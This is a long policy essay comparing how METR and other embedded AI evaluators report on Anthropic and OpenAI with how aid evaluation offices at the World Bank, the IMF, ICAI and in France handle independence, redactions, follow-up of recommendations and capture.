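The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This is a legal right to access, but the Commission has to decide to use it, and occasional demands are quite different from having evaluators permanently based at the company. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access. The proposal will be more valuable if it would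 let evaluators stay when Anthropic wants them to leave.

### The costs of seeing more

An evaluator who learns a company's secrets has to keep them. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to cover the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Most of the confidentiality duties last two years, but those covering trade secrets last as long as the information remains a trade secret. Under such a contract, an evaluator may need permission even to explain the conditions it worked under. Transluce's published terms are clearly better than these.

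METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and even among themselves they call it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. In its policy, METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, and about betting on public prediction markets when they might have inside knowledge. They also shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to something, since a few such answers would reveal what it does have.

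These precautions seem sensible, but they make METR less useful to the public in some ways. Outside official publications, its staff may discuss a company only on the basis of public information, and they avoid sweeping comparisons between companies. So the people who know most about frontier developers can't speak freely about them. Anthropic's contract also separates the six embedded staff from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. If the six find a weakness that OpenAI probably shares, they may be unable to tell the METR team looking for it at OpenAI.

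Evaluators that hold several companies' secrets are also attractive targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key for public models and ran up a large bill, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It already restricted which devices could log in, monitored its systems for intruders and paid outside experts to test them. A university team with a good idea for a test may not be able to afford all that. Stricter security requirements will leave developers with fewer evaluators to choose from and make it harder to replace one that has grown too comfortable with the developer it evaluates.

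Working inside a company may change how an evaluator thinks, even if she makes no friends there. She hears the reason for every shortcut, usually from an intelligent person under pressure, and after a few months the shortcuts may start to look normal. A colleague who had never worked inside the company could read her draft and ask why she had accepted them. But the confidentiality rules may stop that colleague from seeing the evidence, so METR and Anthropic would need to agree in advance on at least one reader who works outside the company and can see everything the embedded team saw.

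## Whom the evaluator reports to and what it may publish

Even when the embedded team and its outside reader agree on a finding that the company will dislike, people who handle the report before it reaches someone who can use it may be able to soften it or hold it back. An evaluator's reporting line defines who receives the report first, who may change it, and who decides whether to release it.

Whom an evaluation office reports to is a separate question from what it may publish, and saying that it "reports to the board" usually answers only the first. An office might send every report to its board but have to let managers edit it first. Another might be free to write whatever it likes but have to wait a year for permission to publish.

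### Three routes for a report

The invented study of rural water found that pumps fail wherever nobody has a budget for repairs. Suppose the evaluators also write that the World Bank's managers had known this for ten years and ignored it. They send a draft to the managers, who object that the study counts twelve working wells as broken and that "ignored" is unfair. If the managers are right about the wells, the evaluators correct the number, but they can keep the word "ignored". Managers who still disagree can write a response, which the office publishes with the study.

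The Director-General then sends the report to the Board without needing management's clearance. The Board oversees the office through its Committee on Development Effectiveness, as the *World Bank Group Evaluation Profile* describes. Committee members can question the evaluators and the managers, and can say they find the study unconvincing, but they don't rewrite it.

At the IMF, managers get a say much earlier. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Guide to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office*, the office consults governments, executive directors, management, staff and outside groups on its choice of topics, and again on an issues paper that sets out the evaluation's questions. ECG's *Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) of the International Monetary Fund* adds that the office's director alone settles the work programme after these consultations. Early consultation helps evaluators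 ask sensible questions, but it also lets managers argue against an awkward question before anyone has collected evidence on it.

Staff see the draft report later so that they can propose factual corrections. They can also use this step to dispute a judgement by calling it a factual error. If the office writes that the Fund acted late in a crisis, a manager can point out that the Fund acted five days before any other lender and ask the office to delete "late" as an error. The office can refuse because it decides which corrections to accept.

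The Executive Board discusses the finished report, and management then writes a plan for the recommendations that the Board has accepted. The office controls the text of its reports. Under its terms of reference, it is expected to publish them, but the Board may withhold one in exceptional circumstances. The terms also require the office to respect the confidentiality of information that governments have given the Fund. The office also reports regularly to the International Monetary and Financial Committee, a group of finance ministers and central bank governors.

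ICAI reports to Parliament through a subgroup of the International Development Committee (Worley, 2020, *Watching the watchdog*). It can read classified documents. A complicated review may take ten months or more, and departments check the draft for errors before the commissioners publish it. MPs can then question officials about the review in public. Andrew Mitchell, the minister who set up ICAI, told Worley that "ministers worry they will be criticized" and that reporting to Parliament instead of to ministers was crucial to ICAI's independence.

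Of the three offices, ICAI has the strongest reporting line but the least protection for its budget. Its reporting line hasn't made it especially harsh. When Worley wrote, most of its reviews gave a mild "amber-green" rating on a traffic-light scale, though some officials still told its chief commissioner that they bore scars.

### Where France put its commission

ICAI impressed Hervé Berville, a French politician and former development economist who had seen its influence while working with British aid officials in Mozambique. In 2020 he was behind a bill to give France a similar commission. The bill became law in August 2021 and attached the commission to the Cour des comptes, the national audit court.

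In April 2024, before the commission had begun work, Parliament passed a second law that moved it to the foreign ministry. That ministry helps decide how France spends its aid, so the evaluator was now inside one of the organisations it was meant to evaluate.

None of the possible host institutions was ideal. An audit court is well protected from ministers, but it has its own procedures and reputation to protect, and may not want a separate body issuing judgements from within it. A parliament can offer publicity, but it can also reorganise its committees. When Worley interviewed ICAI's supporters, they were worried that Britain would merge its aid department with the Foreign Office, leaving the future of ICAI's parliamentary committee unclear. The merger went ahead that September, but the committee survived. A ministry already has offices, staff and files, but it also has the most to lose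 from a critical report.

A commission in the ministry is better than one that exists only in a statute, as long as ministers can't hold up its reports. It would need the right to send each report to Parliament on the day the minister receives it, and to publish by a fixed date whether or not the ministry has replied. Without those rights, France would have done better to keep the commission at the audit court and fix whatever was stopping it from working there.

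### When the board is under review

The World Bank and the IMF rely on boards that are willing to hear bad news. The directors' conflicting interests protect the evaluators, but that protection fails when directors who often oppose each other both want a report to attract little attention. For example, the director for a borrowing country may not want a report on why its water ministry neglected the pumps, and the director for a rich country may represent a government that has told its parliament the programme was a success.

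The board can limit an evaluation report's influence without censoring it. It can put the report at the end of a long agenda, thank the evaluators warmly, and endorse only the vaguest recommendations.

In 2008 the IMF's office tested its Board's tolerance by evaluating the Board itself. Most of its earlier studies had looked at how well a policy adopted by the Board had worked. This one covered all of the Fund's governance, including the ministers' committee, the Board and management. Thomas Bernes, then the office's director, told Bhatt in *Watchdog Releases Report on IMF Corporate governance* that the evaluators began with the formal rules in the Fund's founding treaty and then studied how people worked in practice. They compared the Fund with other international organisations and with good practice in government and business.

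The evaluators found the Fund relatively effective for an organisation with almost every country as a member, but considered some of its structures obsolete. The Board had begun with 12 directors for 44 countries, and its habits had changed only gradually since. The division of responsibilities between the ministers' committee, the Board and management was unclear. Ministers often used their committee as the main channel for giving guidance, although formally it could only advise. The evaluators rated accountability among the weakest parts of the Fund's governance. They wanted the Board to spend less time on daily business and more on supervising management, and to hold management to account for its performance.

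This criticism also matters for the office's reporting line. An evaluator reports to a board because the board is supposed to oversee and judge the managers. If directors spend much of their time making operational decisions with the managers, a report on those decisions is partly a report on the directors.

The office published the evaluation in May 2008, and the Fund's own external relations department interviewed Bernes about it. His single term, the ban on joining the Fund's staff afterwards, and his freedom to choose topics probably helped. He had also been an executive director, so critics could hardly accuse him of not understanding the job. But the Board could have withheld the report and chose not to. That one choice is limited evidence of what it would do with a report that embarrassed particular governments. The office had existed for almost seven years before it evaluated the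 Board.

Most AI developers' boards are less promising recipients for an evaluator's findings. Their directors have a duty to the company, and no member governments appoint them to watch one another. Outside AI evaluators therefore tend to report to the developer and then to the public, with nobody in between, and what the public sees depends mainly on the contract.

### Rights over an AI evaluator's report

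Contracts can give the developer several kinds of control over publication, and can give the evaluator a partial defence.

| Right | Who holds it | What it allows | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Developer | Stopping a report from appearing | The evaluator softens findings to get consent |
| Redaction | Developer | Removing information from the report | Readers get the conclusion without the evidence |
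| Delay | Developer | Postponing publication | The report appears too late to affect a decision |
| Description of what was removed | Evaluator | Telling readers about redactions and whether they matter | A precise description may itself reveal the secret |

An approval right is the worst of these because readers see only the reports that passed. OpenAI's legal and communications staff, for example, had to approve METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. The resulting cuts were small. Sato, writing for METR, listed them as details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None affected METR's conclusions. But if OpenAI had refused to approve a harsher report, the public might never have heard of it.

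The terms have since improved. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026, METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic has no veto over them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. The company says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR also had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

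OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with its four embedded evaluators are similar. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. A short delay may be sensible if a report describes an unfixed security hole, but an unlimited one could keep an unwelcome report from appearing until after the release of the model it covers. The contract should therefore cap the delay, and the evaluator should print the report's completion date.

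An evaluator can still publicly criticize a developer that has only a redaction right. In May 2026, METR published a review concluding that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of a model, but METR thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the survey framed its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

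### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR returned to that possibility in the assessment it published on 5 November 2026. If a model helps build its successor, the successor may arrive sooner and help even more with the next one. That would leave less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. Data analysis used most of the free tokens that Anthropic supplied.

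METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. It worked from Anthropic's scores and records, so the exercise resembled a very thorough desk review with interviews.

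Anthropic also dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The evaluator who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Most but not all of the team agreed. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

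The public evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate is that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did before.

The 95 percent confidence interval for this estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to treat task difficulty. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

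The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later progress look faster than it was. On the other side, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they helped to raise the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building better AI.)

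METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that AI had made each one quicker to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

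In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail. METR found that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

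The investigation also found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which only an evaluator with access to both could have detected. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but more reassuring than the private version.

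### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR's table of what it couldn't discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods instead of more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

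Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and warned that its own willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

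Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than the usual appeal to commercial secrecy. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing the methods that speed it up would make the danger worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company alone decided what to remove. It did let METR publish conclusions that made its August statement look too reassuring, which is some evidence that it wasn't just hiding embarrassing findings. Someone would have to compare the redacted and unredacted versions to be sure.

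Readers can still check part of the benchmark argument by testing released models on public benchmarks, fitting their own trend and seeing how much the answer depends on their assumptions. METR's table also shows them which kinds of evidence are missing. But they can't test the unreleased models, or examine the bottlenecks that might slow progress or the evidence behind much of the 80 percent estimate.

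The part of the case that readers can check is also the weaker part. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and that its rate did not otherwise change. He reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. That may be true, but readers cannot check. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, though he was willing to accept them to get the report.

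The finding also lost its caveats as it spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the story by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### A committee asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete METR safety report within a week, or else an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

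Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, gave a general reason but did not explain individual redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. She accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

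In a reply of the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that good reasons not to publish material did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He also thought Anthropic's answer strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

The IMF's Board has always had what Byrne is asking for. When the Fund's evaluators leave a government's secrets out of a published report, the directors above management can still see the evidence and judge whether the omission was fair. No comparable body can see the evidence behind METR's assessment. METR knows what Anthropic removed, and has sometimes said whether it thought a company's redactions were reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to do its next assessment.

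A parliamentary committee may not be the best choice. Its members and staff aren't specialists in AI, and the more of them who read the report, the more likely a leak is. Anthropic might also worry that other countries' legislatures would ask for the same thing. The committee can formally demand papers but has little means of enforcing the demand, especially against an American company. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report and supports a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be a stronger threat than the committee's demand.

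The UK AI Security Institute would be an easier recipient. It has the technical staff to understand the evidence, it already works with Anthropic on the safety of unreleased models, and it doesn't compete with the company. It could read both versions and tell Byrne's committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether each redaction was needed. Future contracts should name such a reader before the evaluation begins, when neither the company nor the evaluator knows what the report will contain.

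## Whether anyone has to act on the findings

Even if a specialist with all the evidence confirmed that METR was right, Anthropic could carry on as before. Aid evaluators have the same problem. Everyone may agree that pumps fail because nobody has a budget for repairs, yet the next water project may not include one. Agencies have therefore set up procedures for turning recommendations into changes. The IMF's procedure is especially well documented because four outside panels have examined it.

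### How the IMF follows up

Suppose the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office finds that budget cuts under the Fund's lending programmes have closed rural clinics, and recommends that the Fund do more to protect basic health spending. The recommendation then goes through several steps, which Kaberuka, Chia and Meyersson (2018), in *Time for a reboot at a critical time for multilateralism*, describe in their report as the third panel:

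1. **Management response.** The Fund's managers say whether they agree with the recommendation.
2. **Board endorsement.** The Executive Board discusses the evaluation, and a document called the Summing Up records which recommendations the directors endorsed.
3. **Implementation plan.** Staff propose a Management Implementation Plan, which lists what they will do about each endorsed recommendation. The Board's Evaluation Committee discusses the plan, and the evaluation office can comment on it.
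4. **Monitoring report.** Once a year, the committee receives a Periodic Monitoring Report on which of the promised actions are complete and which are still open.

The main weakness is that managers write the plan, so they can choose promises that are easy to keep. In the clinics example, they might promise a guidance note on health spending. Once staff wrote the note, they would have kept their promise and the action would count as complete, but the clinics would still be closed.

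The Summing Up is another weak point. The Managing Director chairs the Board and also leads the management that the evaluators may have criticised. In 2018, the Fund's strategy department usually wrote its first draft in consultation with other departments, which could include those under evaluation. Small changes in wording matter, because "directors agreed that the Fund should protect health spending" commits managers to much more than "directors saw merit in further attention to health spending".

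The 2013 panel wanted the chair of the Evaluation Committee to take over the Summing Up, but the Board refused. Kaberuka and colleagues thought the conflict of interest was less serious than the panel had, because directors check the text closely. They suggested that the Fund's Secretary prepare the draft, since the Secretary's department has no stake in the evaluation, and that the evaluation office be free to comment on it.

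For several years the strategy department also prepared the monitoring report, so part of management was assessing how well management had carried out its own plan.

### What the four panels found

The first panel complained in 2006 that the Fund had no systematic way of following up evaluations. The Board responded in 2007 by introducing the implementation plans and monitoring reports. In 2013 the second panel found that these weren't working well. According to García-Silva and colleagues' summary of its findings, the Fund often failed to carry out recommendations fully or effectively, partly because the Board took too little responsibility for the process and partly because management had a conflict of interest. The Fund's internal auditors then took over the monitoring report.

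The auditors' reports were detailed and candid, so the 2018 panel could see how much remained undone. Of the 96 actions in the latest report, 42 were still open, and 32 of those had problems that needed management or the Board to step in. Some actions, such as a promise to strengthen "incentives to speak truth to power", could never be finished by a particular date. Later events had made others obsolete. But some were still open simply because nobody had enforced them. As far as the panel could tell, the managers and staff responsible had never had to explain a delay to the committee in person. The auditors and the strategy department attended instead.

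The panel's main finding was that the office lacked "traction", meaning influence on what the Fund does. In the panel's survey, 85 percent of executive directors said the office's evaluations had "a fair amount" of traction, and none chose the top rating. In a separate 2017 staff survey, almost two-thirds of respondents thought the office had little influence on their work. Only 26 percent of staff replied, and those who ignored the survey probably ignored the office's reports too, so the office's real influence may have been lower.

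Kaberuka and colleagues blamed the Board, the managers and the office itself. The Board endorsed recommendations but paid little attention to what happened to them. Managers spoke warmly of the office but gave busy staff no reason to learn from it. The office's reports averaged 19,400 words, about twice the limit for the Fund's own regular reports on the largest economies, and some of its recommendations were too general to carry out.

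The first of these causes seems the most important. Managers are busy, and they will neglect a recommendation if the directors who endorsed it never ask about it again. Shorter reports wouldn't change that. The panel wanted the full Board to discuss the monitoring report at a formal meeting, with the responsible managers present. It also wanted the Fund to drop obsolete actions, rewrite vague ones and track changes in culture separately, through surveys and interviews. The auditors were already making some similar changes.

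By 2024, the fourth panel saw important progress. Endorsed recommendations now become part of each department's work plan. But the panel warned that the Board could overestimate a recommendation's benefits while managers underestimated its cost, leaving a backlog that nobody felt responsible for. In its survey, over 30 percent of staff rated management's effectiveness in carrying out the office's recommendations negatively, though this figure is rough because only 158 people replied.

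The two most recent panels disagreed about whether the office or managers should supply the detail. Kaberuka and colleagues wanted the office to write specific, measurable recommendations that managers couldn't easily evade. García-Silva and colleagues thought the office should stick to strategy and make no more than about six recommendations, because the Fund's staff know best how to put them into practice. Managers would then have to make their plans specific and measurable.

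The 2024 approach would probably produce more workable plans, but it also gives managers more freedom to choose easy actions. It therefore depends on another of the panel's proposals, to give the evaluation office a formal say on whether each plan matches what the Board endorsed. The panel also wanted managers to explain any delays in writing before each discussion of the monitoring report. At the World Bank, managers report on their own progress and the evaluation office checks their account, much as it validates completion reports.

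### Why an acceptance rate can mislead

The government accepted 16 of the 18 recommendations ICAI made in the reviews it published in 2025-26, and partially accepted the other two. ICAI could therefore report a full or partial acceptance rate of 100 percent.

This shows that officials were willing to take the reviews seriously in public, but it is weak evidence of how much UK aid changed. In the wells example, an evaluator might recommend that the ministry "give greater attention to maintenance". The ministry can accept this at once, because almost anything would satisfy it. If she instead recommends that the ministry build no more wells until it has a repair budget, it may refuse. The second recommendation is more useful, but a refusal would lower her acceptance rate.

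ICAI uses the acceptance rate as one of its performance indicators, which gives it a reason to prefer recommendations that are easy to accept. There is no evidence that it has chosen easy recommendations to raise the rate. But an evaluator can start to favour them without noticing, because a recommendation that officials have already said they can accept also seems realistic. The 2018 IMF panel raised the same concern about judging the Fund's office by how often the Board endorsed its recommendations. A high "hit rate" might mean that the recommendations were good, but aiming for one could deter the office from raising important issues that lacked broad support.

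Partial acceptance also makes ICAI's acceptance rate harder to interpret, because a government can agree with a recommendation's aim but decline to take the recommended action. There were only 18 recommendations across the three reviews, so counting the two partially accepted ones as rejected would lower the rate from 100 to 89 percent.

ICAI's checks on older recommendations are better evidence. After it reviewed the £500 million Blue Planet Fund, the government strengthened the fund's management and oversight and ended programmes with a weak focus on poverty. When ICAI followed up its 2021 review of fraud, it found the government was looking for fraud more actively and had improved its whistleblowing procedures. These are changes in what officials do, although some might have happened without ICAI, and ICAI has an interest in claiming credit for them. Oxford Policy Management, a consultancy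 that ICAI commissioned to study its influence, found some real changes but said the effect varied between reviews and depended on the government's willingness and capacity to respond.

The government has six weeks to publish a response to each full ICAI review. ICAI published its review of the aid spending target on 12 March 2026 and received the response on 28 April, five days late. Even a late response is useful, because officials have to say publicly which recommendations they accept, and ICAI can check a year later what they did.

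### METR's objections to Anthropic's February report

Outside AI evaluators have no comparable procedure, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what happens without one. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that a model able to replace researchers could quickly produce dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models and were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

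The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Even if all 16 people had chosen "unlikely", Anthropic couldn't have concluded that the risk was very low.

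Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticises the decision to follow up only the worrying answers, since staff may feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

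METR also thought that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because a model might greatly speed up AI research by running all the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic had assumed that automation would show up in AI research before it became dangerous in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was likely but wanted to see an argument for it.

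Despite its objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in the most important fields, and nobody had credibly reported it doing so during months of public use. METR wrote that without such outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical.

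That makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. Months of public use can help show that a model was safe to release, but only after the company has released it. A reviewer who had to decide before the release would have had the survey, some test results and whatever else Anthropic chose to share.

### What Anthropic changed

METR gave Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions, one covering the risk report as it stood and the other covering the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it.

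METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had never directly answered the main question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR dropped these two points from the second version, which still contained seven objections, four of them significant. The corrections would make Anthropic's description of the survey more accurate, but they wouldn't improve the survey or the argument that relied on it. An acceptance rate for METR's objections would give the objection about the word "modest" the same weight as the objection to the whole argument about faster AI progress.

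METR had used the same method in March for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and a revised version of 3 March, and promised another review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion. Publishing both reviews partly serves the purpose of an IMF monitoring report, because readers can see what was wrong and what the company was expected to fix, but it doesn't cover objections that the company has not tried to address.

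Anthropic's next risk report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It has sections on an updated threshold for the automation of AI research and on changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds "noticeably less conviction" and notes that the company's best task-based tests no longer gave it much information.

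In August, Anthropic also estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two, a figure METR later thought too reassuring. Providing an estimate partly addressed METR's objection that a model could be dangerous before it automated everything. In May, METR had also recommended tracking earlier signs of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency.

METR may have prompted these changes, but Anthropic also had its own reasons, because its old tests had stopped working and its newer models were more capable. An item-by-item reply to the May review would have shown whether the review prompted them. METR's November review still rated the catastrophic risk as low. By then, the dispute had moved from whether Anthropic had shown that its model was far from dangerous to whether its newer models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

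### Advice, answers and vetoes

METR's account of the terms for its May review mentions no duty on Anthropic to reply to the findings or correct its report. It does describe Anthropic's powers to remove sensitive information and veto publication, neither of which the company used. Anthropic had the same powers over the October review of its section on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they made minor changes after hearing its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

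Anthropic has often disclosed more than it had to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises the company for revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information in August that it could have withheld. But a company that answers criticism voluntarily can choose which criticisms to answer.

An evaluator's findings can have very different force, depending on what the evaluated body has to do about them.

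| Force of the findings | What the evaluated body must do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | METR, in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| A duty to answer publicly | Say which recommendations it accepts and what it will do | ICAI, whose full reviews get a government response; the IMF's office, once the Board has endorsed a recommendation |
| Power to stop | Halt the loan, programme or release | None of the three aid offices |

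The World Bank's office, the IMF's office and ICAI have never been able to stop a loan or a programme. ICAI is formally an advisory body. The IMF's office is also barred from interfering with current programmes, and the ban has a practical purpose. García-Silva and colleagues warn that evaluating a lending programme's effects while it is under way could disrupt confidential negotiations with the borrower.

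There is good reason not to give evaluators the power to block projects. An evaluator who could block a water project would share responsibility for every project she let through. If the pumps later broke, she would be evaluating her own decision and would have the same reason as the project team to call the result satisfactory. Managers would also have much more reason to pressure her.

Aid evaluators don't need a veto because the officials they report to have one. The IMF's Board can refuse a loan, and British ministers can close a programme after reading ICAI's review. They often don't use these powers, but they can act on a finding even if the programme's managers disagree with it.

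METR's findings go to the company that decides whether to release the model. Anthropic used to limit itself somewhat through its scaling policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the third version of the policy abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a threshold turns out to be badly designed, as early ones often are. But it also lets Anthropic decide, when METR finds that a model may have crossed a threshold, both whether METR is right and what to do about it.

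A duty to answer would be much easier to introduce than a power to stop, and a developer could already accept one by contract. Within six weeks of a review, the developer would say publicly whether it accepted each objection, and why. Its next risk report would begin with what it had done about each objection, and the evaluator would decide which were resolved. For example, after METR's May review, Anthropic would have had to say by late June whether it still considered a survey whose lowest answer was "less than 50 percent" good evidence that a risk was very low.

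## How evaluators are captured

A developer that has to answer every objection in public will prefer evaluators who raise fewer of them, and it may never need to ask them to. Evaluators can come to serve the interests of the body they judge without anyone ordering or bribing them. Economists call this capture when it happens to regulators. Captured evaluators may be honest people who would resent the term. George Stigler, who made the idea famous, argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

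### Four explanations for a mild report

Evaluators are captured if they write a milder report than they would have written about people they didn't depend on. Suppose an evaluation office rates a village wells project "satisfactory" and doesn't mention the broken pumps until page 40. The evaluators may have been captured, but they may also have been right, careless or polite.

A favourable evaluation may reflect honest agreement with the project team, carelessness, courtesy or capture, and each leaves different signs. If the evaluators honestly agreed with the team, a second group with the same evidence and no ties to the Bank should usually agree too. Careless evaluators make mistakes in both directions, so they also mark down some good projects, whereas a captured evaluator's mistakes mostly favour the evaluated body. Courtesy affects the tone but not the verdict, as when an evaluator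 writes that the team faced difficult conditions but half the pumps failed. Burying the pump failures on page 40 goes beyond courtesy, because it changes what most readers will conclude.

These patterns show up only across many reports, so a single report rarely proves capture. A single request can also be ambiguous, because a manager who asks for a change to a draft may be correcting a mistake. *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion* (Pleger and Sager, 2018) proposed three tests for telling good influence from bad, and *Don't you forget about me* (Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn, 2023) applied them to the people who commission evaluations. The evaluator asks whether the person is acting knowingly, whether the change would make the evaluation worse, and whether it would violate scientific standards. The more often the answer is yes, the more destructive the influence.

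Quality and scientific standards are sensible tests of influence, but the influencer's awareness seems less important. A manager who sincerely thinks the pumps are a minor matter can do as much damage as one who knows better, and may be more persuasive. Schmidli and colleagues cite a Swiss survey in which clients were often unaware that their evaluators felt pressed to change results. The tests also assume that somebody is influencing the evaluator, but a captured evaluator may skew the results without any outside pressure.

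### From the choice of topic to the final draft

Capture can begin with the choice of what to evaluate. Suppose an office has room for one more study next year. It could examine rural water, where several projects have failed and a powerful manager is in charge, or staff training, which nobody will fight about. It picks staff training and justifies the choice by saying, correctly, that the data are better. The report may be rigorous and even harsh, but the failed water projects escape scrutiny for another year. This kind of capture is very hard to detect because readers can't compare the report with one the office never wrote.

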